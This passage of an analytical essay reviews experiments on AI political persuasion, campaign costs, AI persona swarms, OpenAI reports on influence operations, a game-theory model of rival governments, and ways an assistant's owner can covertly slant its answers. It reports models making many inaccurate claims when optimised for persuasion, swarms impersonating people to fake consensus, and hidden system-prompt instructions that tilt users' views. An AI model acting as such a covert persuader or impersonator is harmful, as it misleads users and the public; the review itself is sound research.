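Personalisation added only 0.43pp on average, and never more than 1pp. The researchers tried describing the participant in the model's instructions, fine-tuning on personalised conversations, and giving the participant's data to the reward model. The data consisted of the person's starting opinion and reasons and, in the later studies, nine items such as age, education and party. This is reasonably close to what a campaign buys from a data broker, but much less than an assistant could learn from two years of somebody's private conversations, so the small gain doesn't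 establish what a company with such records could do.

Another model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered accuracy in the open-weight models by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older version, but its accuracy was about 12.5 points lower.

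Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, strategy, post-training and personalisation. It was 15.9 percentage points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the statement. In these conversations the AI made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in the average conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

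The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect after controlling for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce many factual claims runs out of accurate ones. People still come away with false beliefs, so an operator who optimises only for persuasion can end up manipulating them without asking the model to lie.

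### Frontier models against advertisements

Most of the models in these experiments are old. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and compared the models with real campaign advertisements. The two issues were American: a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who ended up on the side the persuader argued for, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the percentage-point figures from the British experiments.

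In August 2025, conversations with four models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points relative to a placebo group, while a 30- to 60-second advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the models raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier experiment.

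The comparison also doesn't control for time spent. The median conversation ran to seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot, so people spent much longer with the AI than with the advertisement. A campaign can still use the result to estimate what it would gain by replacing advertisements with chatbot conversations, provided voters agreed to take part.

A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer systems, in which each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. These overall estimates are uncertain, but Claude also came first and Grok last on each issue.

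Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. This fits their earlier finding, in a similar test, of no significant difference between an older Claude model and human advertisements. The ranking of models fits less well, because Grok 4 was the least persuasive in the comparison even though xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. The experiment didn't vary capability while holding the developer's post-training constant, so it can't separate their effects.

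Chen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that facts are always the best strategy. They used the same fact-heavy instruction as the British team. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-5 the share of people who changed sides fell from 20.4% to 11.0%. In the transcripts, attitude change was strongly associated with suggestions to take action, such as signing a petition, but not with prominent use of sources and numbers. These correlations don't establish cause, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

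### AI against expert humans

The newest large experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with a human or an AI without knowing which. The AI models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, all released in 2026.

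The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to win. The researchers selected the best members of the public through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
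|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had eight hours with a tool that showed them the AI's instructions, their own results, and what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. They improved by 1.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

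The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, which agrees with the 2025 results but not with those of Chen and colleagues. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were rather than counting claims.

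Participants were poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate.

These results compare AI with humans, whereas premise 2 compares people who have more AI with people who have less, so they are weaker evidence about the premise than they seem. Six replies of 294 words total fewer than 1,800 words, which take very little inference compute to generate by 2026 standards. Anyone with a subscription to one of these models can have the advantage over a debating champion. That advantage would favour the owners of compute only against opponents who had no such AI or couldn't afford to run it for as many people.

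The AI was also more persuasive than people when money was at stake. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. For this experiment, the AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, because facts about an issue may not be what moves people to act.

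*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found evidence for that distinction. It tested each of five AI models in three kinds of conversation and found no correlation between how much each of the 15 combinations changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. In a follow-up, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. A reward model trained on opinion ratings may therefore be of limited use for getting people to sign, donate or turn out.

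### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, which is a lot for one conversation of about nine minutes. Participants are therefore unlikely to have merely been polite to the experimenters.

The persuasive effects were smaller after a longer interval. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the contests with expert humans to rate the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3pp to 0.4pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6pp to 1.5pp. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a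 new donation about four and a half months later.

Nobody knows whether further conversations would sustain or strengthen the persuasive effect. If they did, inference compute would matter more than it appears to from a single conversation, because someone who could afford to talk to people every month would keep an advantage that fades after a one-off campaign.

### Who gains from better persuasion methods

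In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training produced large gains in persuasiveness. They concluded that powerful actors with privileged access to the best methods could have a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. But they also found that a reward model turned a small open-weight model into a strong persuader. They concluded that people with little compute, including those who want to spread extremist ideas or stir up unrest abroad, might therefore build their own persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

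The results give a rough idea of how large the advantage could be. The best combination of methods achieved 15.9pp, and the small Llama model with its reward model achieved about 9pp, a gap of roughly 7pp. This gap overstates the effect of greater resources, because the 15.9pp comes from the most effective conversations while the 9pp is an average over good and bad strategies. Anyone can also tell a model to use more facts, which alone added over 2pp on average. If the gap faded as fast as the effects did in the first month, 2.5 to 3pp would remain. A rival in late 2026 could also start from an open-weight model far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, although these experiments did not measure how persuasive such models are.

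Data may be a bigger obstacle for small groups than computing power. The reward model needed more than 56,000 conversations with people who had rated their opinions before and after. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not let them share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, citing privacy and the risk that people could use transcripts labeled with persuasion results to train persuasive models. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could collect similar data by asking a small fraction of them a few questions, while a residents' association would have to recruit and pay participants. This is probably the clearest way a large developer could keep an advantage in persuasion even if its underlying model were no better than anyone else's.

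Hackenburg and colleagues add that model suppliers could gain power even if every campaign had the same access, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Systems and situations without a test

The newest models tested in experiments with people are from the first half of 2026. The experiments don't include Claude Mythos, Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, and the line relating training compute to persuasion is based on models from 2025 and earlier. Extending that line to systems much more capable than any human assumes that they would persuade in the same way, only somewhat better. Such systems might find methods that no current model uses. There may also be psychological limits on how much anyone's views can change in one sitting, in which case even a vastly more capable system would be only slightly more persuasive.

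The effect of longer reasoning is also unknown. Many recent models can use inference compute to work through a problem before they answer, which has greatly improved their performance in areas such as mathematics. In the contests with debaters, the AI replied in under a second, which left almost no time for such reasoning. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) compares models with this "thinking" switched on and off, but they try to persuade other AI models. An AI model changing its answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of how a voter would respond. An experiment that gave the same model one second, one minute and ten minutes of reasoning before each reply to a person would test premise 2 more directly than most of the experiments above.

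All the conversations were between strangers, usually once per issue, and participants were paid. Outside the laboratory, many people would not give a political chatbot nine minutes. In 2021 Barnes worried most about a different case, an assistant that someone has relied on for a year. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset built to study repeated conversations, contains over 30,000 turns and measurements taken after each session. It notes that existing studies often measure a single exposure and its immediate effect. Even repeated sessions in a study are quite different from a relationship in which a person asks for advice every day and has no reason to think that anyone is trying to persuade them.

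Another gap in the evidence is how persuasive companies' internal models are without guardrails. The public versions had almost no guardrails against ordinary political argument. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots agreed to persuade people in every conversation, and in the second a chatbot refused only once. Removing refusals would matter more for posing as a friend, threatening someone, or exploiting a mental illness. Telling Llama 3.1 to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a mild test of lying because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger tests would require researchers to actually deceive or frighten people, and ethics committees would be unlikely to approve them. A company or government could run such tests on its own users without publishing the results.

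## From single conversations to public opinion: numbers, attention and rivals

In the experiments, participants had agreed to talk, and nobody argued for the other side. A real campaign has to find people willing to listen, while its opponents try to win over the same public. Premise 3 is that an advantage in AI still affects public opinion under these conditions.

### From one conversation to an average

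The effect on a whole population depends on how many people a campaign reaches, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts:

average shift = (share of people reached × persuasive effect × share of the effect that lasts) − shift achieved by opponents

Suppose 5% of a country's adults each have one conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and the campaign has no opponents. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 percentage points (pp) of persuasion, and about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At those rates, the tenfold increase would shift the country's average opinion by an extra 0.08pp (5% of 1.59) at first and 0.03pp after a month.

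Better persuasion methods would add more, and a larger audience would add more still.

| Change to the campaign | Extra shift at once (pp) | Left after a month (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, 5% of people reached | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Best tested methods instead of a small open-weight model with a reward model, 5% reached | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Reach raised from 5% to 20%, at an effect of 9.4pp | 1.41 | 0.56 |

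The 9.4pp figure is an assumption, but it falls within the 8.6 to 11.8pp range that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for four commercial models. On these numbers, quadrupling the audience shifts opinion about eighteen times as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Both gains fade, since only about 15% of the AI's effect in the contests with expert humans remained after five to ten months. At that rate, the 1.41pp gain would shrink to 0.2pp.

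These are points on an attitude scale, not votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 0-to-100 scale of support is still opposed. If opinions were spread evenly across the scale, an average shift of one point would move about 1% of people across the midpoint. In a country where most people are close to 0 or 100, far fewer would cross.

The formula also assumes that the people a campaign reaches respond like paid study participants and don't discuss its argument with anyone afterwards. Friends could spread the argument further or talk someone out of it.

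### What ten million conversations cost

Compute could still limit a campaign's reach if conversations were expensive. Suppose a campaign wants ten million conversations, one each with 20% of the adults in a country that has 50 million. Each conversation takes 3,000 tokens of output, or roughly 2,200 words, which is somewhat more than the AI wrote in a typical contest with a champion debater. At $10 per million tokens, the total of 30 billion tokens would cost $300,000. If the chatbot wrote 12 candidates for every reply for a reward model to choose from, the writing would cost $3.6 million, and scoring the candidates would cost extra.

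The $10 price is an assumption, but researchers' spending suggests that the total is roughly the right size. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent about $0.05 per conversation on inference, which would come to $500,000 for ten million conversations. The chatbots in their survey experiments typically wrote fewer than 300 words, so much of this cost was probably for input. The $300,000 excludes input, although a model has to process its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply. With a more expensive model, at $50 per million tokens, the output would cost $1.5 million, or $18 million with 12 candidates.

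### What attention costs

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, which they take from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion test only acceptance, because researchers pay people to take part.

To measure acceptance themselves, they ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In one, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state college tuition, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points about five weeks later. In the other, on three issues, a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

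They then tested whether people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. They advertised one on Meta's social media platforms, first with no reward and then with a $1 reward, and calculated the price of recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. To estimate the cost per person persuaded, they assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points.

| How the campaign finds people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
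|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Inference made up only one or two per cent of the cost of each conversation. At the two Meta prices, ten million conversations would cost between $26 million and $37 million, compared with a few hundred thousand dollars for generating the text.

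A campaign might not be able to buy ten million conversations at any price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with a reward, 73, or fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, more than a billion people would have to see the advertisement to produce ten million conversations, about four times the number of adults in the United States. The 5% reach in the formula is therefore generous for a campaign that relies on a single round of advertising. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win over about 57,000 people, and that recruiting every American user of Prolific would win over 5,500.

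They estimate that conventional video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, which makes chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey is assumed to carry over to real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate that share. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest for advertisements and applied no reduction to chatbots. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots could also cost more than they estimate, because people recruited through Prolific engaged with the chatbot more willingly than people who came from Meta.

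Compute would become the larger expense if good arguments needed long reasoning. If a model produced 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each of seven replies, ten million conversations would cost another $7 million at the assumed price. If it reasoned at that length for 12 candidate replies each time, the added cost would be about $84 million, well above the cost of recruitment. No experiment with human participants has yet shown that such reasoning makes a chatbot more persuasive.

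A company doesn't have to recruit an audience if people already use its assistant. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbot services had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. For everyone else, attention is scarcer than compute, and a campaign with more money can buy more attention whether or not its AI is better.

### Experiments before real elections

Opinions about a tuition policy may be easier to change than opinions about a presidential candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the United States, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them, then rated their preference again. The chatbot moved them a couple of percentage points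 towards its candidate, according to Scientific American. If such a chatbot reached 5% of voters and had the same effect, it would shift the national average by about 0.1 percentage points.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, so an effect measured in one country is a poor guide to another. The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports shifts of about ten points among 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before that year's presidential vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less. Americans may have moved less because they had been arguing about Trump for nearly a decade.

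Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that the results may not carry over to real political environments. The experiments could understate a chatbot's real influence, because people might resist it more when they know its purpose, or overstate it, because people might never talk to it outside a study.

### Swarms of AI personas

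A campaign that can't get people to open a chat window could instead post where they already spend their time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how groups of AI agents might do this. In their definition, the agents in a malicious swarm:

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
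- adapt to the reactions of people and platforms,
- need little human supervision, and
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts tended to post near-identical messages on a fixed schedule. Platforms could find them because independent people rarely behave so alike. An AI swarm could give each account its own slang, photograph and posting times.

Swarms could increase every part of the formula. The accounts could like each other's posts so that a platform's ranking system shows those posts to more people. They could stay in a community for months, giving the effect less time to fade. They could make each post more convincing, since people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

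In the tram vote, a resident who reads posts by forty neighbours in favour of the line has some reason to take notice, because forty people who decided independently probably know more between them than one person does. If a single operator wrote all forty posts, the resident has heard from only one person. Even if each post is accurate, the resident comes away with a false belief about how much support the line has in town.

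More inference compute would let an operator run more personas, but generating their text would be cheap. Ten thousand personas that each wrote 50 posts a day, at 100 tokens per post, would produce 50 million tokens a day, which would cost $500 at the price assumed above. Reading and reacting to other people's posts would add to that cost. Obtaining ten thousand accounts that have real followers and survive the platform's checks would be harder.

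In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, which worked for the Russian state, ran a campaign on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held the agency's human operators back. They also point out that the agency wanted to spread doubt and distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout don't fully capture. But producing more posts may not help an operation much if hardly anyone outside a small group sees them.

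Platforms have mixed incentives to intervene. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue, but a platform loses money if real users leave because they can no longer find each other. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts fill people's feeds, readers and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts and existing fame. Attention would then return to politicians, celebrities and large media organisations, making it harder for new accounts, including AI accounts, to gain influence.

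Most of this is projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, still describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". It suggests that the uneven availability of training data across languages may hold back fully autonomous operations.

### Influence operations that OpenAI has found

OpenAI publishes reports on covert influence operations that it finds among its users. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread. A Category One operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. A Category Three operation uses several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences.

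OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. The operators of one posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The other campaign posted comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy, most of which got little or no visible reaction. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One and found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread beyond its own activity either.

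A Russian operation did somewhat better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed research institute in Israel with a website full of expert articles and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. In a sample of 36 articles on the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

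OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concludes that the popularity of the posting account was probably one of the main reasons for the difference. This fits what Chen and colleagues found with advertisements, where the text was also cheap to produce but hard to get in front of an audience.

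These reports cover only operations that used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI caught. The most capable operators may be missing, and OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines. OpenAI was also a target of the tariff campaign's wider network, and it has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres. The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads, so a low rating is only indirect evidence that nobody changed their mind.

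### The case for expecting small effects

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing campaign methods. Much of the evidence supports this. The paper draws on earlier work covering 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal persuasive effects. If chatbots lost as much of their effect outside experiments as the median expert expected advertisements to lose, the 1.41pp gain from reaching 20% of people instead of 5% would fall to about 0.2pp, before any fading over time.

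Tailoring messages to the reader and interacting with them, two supposed strengths of AI, may also add little persuasive power. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with generic AI messages and found neither clearly more persuasive. The result on tailoring agrees with the small gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personal data. The result on interaction conflicts with their finding that a conversation was much more persuasive than a message from the same model, perhaps because the two teams designed their conversations differently.

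Chatbots have improved since these studies. A more persuasive chatbot lowers the cost of each persuaded voter, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to click on the advertisement. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran in August 2025, newer chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, and three members of the original team now describe the models as a potential threat to democratic societies. On tuition, the immediate gap between chatbots and advertisements had grown by about half. If the lasting effect had grown as much, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to roughly $50.

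A shift of 0.1 percentage points could decide a very close election, yet it is far too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. A finding of "no detectable effect" therefore does not rule out an effect large enough to change the result. But a would-be manipulator could not rely on such a small shift, because nobody can know in advance that an election will be close enough for it to matter.

The evidence therefore counts against the idea that an outsider with better AI could convert a population through advertisements and fake accounts. It is much weaker evidence about an organisation that already has the public's attention, such as a government that controls broadcasting or a company with a popular AI assistant.

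### When rivals cancel out

Kokotajlo's early essay raised the possibility that the balance between ideologies would not change if all of them had equally good persuasion tools. In the formula, two opposing campaigns cancel out if they reach the same number of people, with the same effect, at the same time, but real campaigns seldom meet all three conditions.

Budgets are the most obvious difference. If a government reaches 20% of voters and the opposition reaches 5%, and each shifts the voters it reaches by an average of 9.4 percentage points, the government has a net gain of 1.41 points across all voters. To cancel that gain without reaching more people, the opposition would need an effect of 37.6 points. The most persuasive combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had an estimated average effect of 15.9 points. Competition also makes audiences more expensive. Chen and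 colleagues note that advertising prices tend to rise before a major election as more campaigns try to buy space. If both sides get better AI, much of their extra spending may go to the platforms that sell this space.

Timing can favour the side that campaigns last. Suppose each side reaches 20% of voters, one a month before the vote and the other on the final day. Each campaign shifts opinion by 1.88pp, but by the time people vote, the early campaign's effect has faded to 0.75pp while the late campaign's remains in full. A first mover keeps its lead only if it turns persuasion into something that fades more slowly, such as a change in the law or a large following. OpenAI made a similar point about the Russian institute, which mattered less for its current audience than as a credible-looking organisation that its operators could expand later.

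A side that sticks to accurate claims loses less persuasive power in conversation than one might expect. In the most persuasive setting of the 2025 experiments, the AI made about seven inaccurate claims per conversation. At about 0.30pp per claim, dropping all seven without replacing them would reduce the persuasive effect by roughly 2pp. A careful campaign could replace them with accurate claims if it had enough. The disadvantage may be greater on social media. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could simply counter malicious ones, because posts that provoke outrage and fear spread more widely, and honest groups won't impersonate people or exploit their emotions.

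Two parties could use the same chatbot, with the same instructions to be truthful, and still mislead voters to different degrees. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the voter experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argue that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even under such instructions, because of imbalances in the information they draw on.

Opposing campaigns can change a country even when they leave average opinion unchanged. If each side talks only to its own supporters and makes them more certain, the two groups move apart. A rebuttal also does not cancel out a campaign that only aims to confuse people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome being caught, since people who learn that a discussion was full of fake accounts may stop trusting the real ones.

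In the experiments described so far, participants heard an AI argue only one side of an issue. To test whether the effects of opposing arguments cancel out, researchers could have the same people talk to chatbots for both sides and vary the order, the number of conversations and the quality of the models.

### A model of rivals who take turns in power

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to work out what public opinion a ruling group would want if it could pay to change it. The simplest version has a single group that stays in power and works as follows:

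1. In each term, circumstances determine which of two policies the group wants. It can carry out that policy only if at least half of the public supports it.
2. The group can pay to change public support. The cost rises faster than the size of the change, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.
3. The next term begins with the level of support that the last one left behind, but the group may now want the other policy.

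Such a group does best when the public is close to evenly divided, because a small push is then enough to get whichever policy it wants next. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", where polarization means only that the public is evenly split, not that the two halves dislike each other. Cheaper persuasion produces an even split faster.

When a second group is added, the two alternate in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly divided public is now dangerous for the group in power, because its rival can win the public over just as easily. The group in power may therefore prefer a majority so large that its rival won't find it worthwhile to overturn. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock".

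To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the game lasts two terms, each group values getting its policy for one term at 1, and moving a share x of the public costs 25x². Moving 10 points then costs 0.25 and moving 20 points costs 1, so neither group will pay to move opinion more than 20 points for one term's policy. The group now in government has 60% support for the policy it wants. There is an 80% chance that it will want the same policy next term, when its rival is in power, and it values next term's result at 90% of this term's.

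- If the government does nothing, it gets its policy now. Next term the rival can always get what it wants by moving opinion 10 points at most, and the government gets nothing. The total value is 1.
- If the government pays 0.25 to raise support to 70%, the rival would have to pay 1 to overturn the majority and would gain nothing by it. The total value is 1 − 0.25 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 1.47.

The government raises support to 70%. If it had no rival and expected to stay in power, it would instead lower support slightly, to about 58%, to make a later change of policy easier.

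No majority is safe once persuasion is so cheap that a group can move half of the population for less than a policy is worth, because the group can then overturn even unanimous opinion. In the example, this happens if costs fall by a factor of more than six. When Kunievsky simulated many terms, high costs left wide ranges of public opinion in which neither group changed anything, while low costs led both groups to push the public towards an even split.

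The model leaves out much of what matters in the experiments. In the model, opinion stays where a group puts it until someone pays to move it again, whereas more than half of a chatbot's effect disappeared within a month. Only the group in power can change opinion, so no opposition campaigns against it during its term. The two groups alternate on a fixed schedule, so winning over the public never helps either of them win an election. The difficulty of getting attention is included only as part of the cost of changing opinion.

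Kunievsky also gives both groups the same costs, but the example can be extended to unequal access to AI. The majority a government needs for safety depends on what persuasion costs its rival. If persuasion cost the rival four times as much, the rival would move opinion by no more than 10 points, and the government's existing 60% would already be safe. The government would get a total value of 1.72 without spending anything on persuasion.

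## Control over the AI assistants that people consult

Campaigns have trouble finding people who will listen to a chatbot, but the owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. Users come with their own questions, often about subjects they know little about, and few expect an argument. Premise 4 is that those who control such an assistant can steer its users' beliefs without their noticing.

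### Ways to tilt an answer

The owner of an AI assistant can influence its answers through the training data. A model that learns from a hundred articles in favour of a policy and ten against it will probably describe the policy favourably. During post-training, the people or the reward model scoring candidate answers can give higher marks to one side's arguments. Developers also put instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. Users normally can't see them, and the developer can change them for everyone within minutes. An assistant that searches the web depends on the pages it retrieves, so the owner can change its answers without changing the model by removing a newspaper from its search results.

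In the tram vote, the owner would need only one hidden sentence in the system prompt, telling the assistant to start with the benefits and keep the drawbacks short. This method is risky because users can sometimes get an assistant to repeat its system prompt. Slanting the assistant through post-training leaves no such text, but it takes more work and more people are likely to know about it.

An assistant can also be slanted without anyone intending it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "latent persuasion" for the influence a model has when it produces some views more often than others, whether or not a designer chose those views.

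### How many people use assistants

In early 2026, OpenAI said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT every week, and that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. Later that year, CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement that its models had more than one billion active users. The two counts may not be comparable, because the newer one covers all of OpenAI's models and has no stated time period for counting a user as active.

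The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. The institute's 2026 survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17%. Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in the UK or the US.

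These figures understate how often people consult AI on public matters. Someone who asks a chatbot what a zoning reform would do may not think of that as getting news. Search engines also show AI summaries to people who have never opened a chatbot. By March 2026 Google had introduced its summaries in every surveyed market except France, although it turns them off for some questions about breaking news.

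About a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. The owner of an assistant could therefore influence which sources people believe, including those that might report on the assistant. Many users also don't check the answers. In 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

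Because people use an assistant regularly, its influence need not fade as it would after a single conversation. Suppose an assistant that gives slanted answers on an issue moves its users' opinions by 2 percentage points a month, and 40% of any shift remains a month later, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the monthly shifts add up, the total approaches 3.3 points (2 ÷ 0.6). If a third of adults use the assistant, average opinion would move by about 1.1 points and stay there as long as the answers remained slanted. An advertising campaign that reached 5% of adults once would have a much smaller effect. But no experiment has tested whether such shifts add up, and most users would not ask about the same issue every month.

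### Experiments with biased assistants

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without taking any suggestion. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

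*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by the same group, with 2,582 people. In one, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the new information can't explain the whole shift. Weeks before the other experiment, the researchers recorded participants' views on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, and participants again moved towards the assistant's side.

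An assistant that answers questions can have similar effects. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing that it might be biased. In one task, participants gave their opinion on obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after learning about them from the model. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

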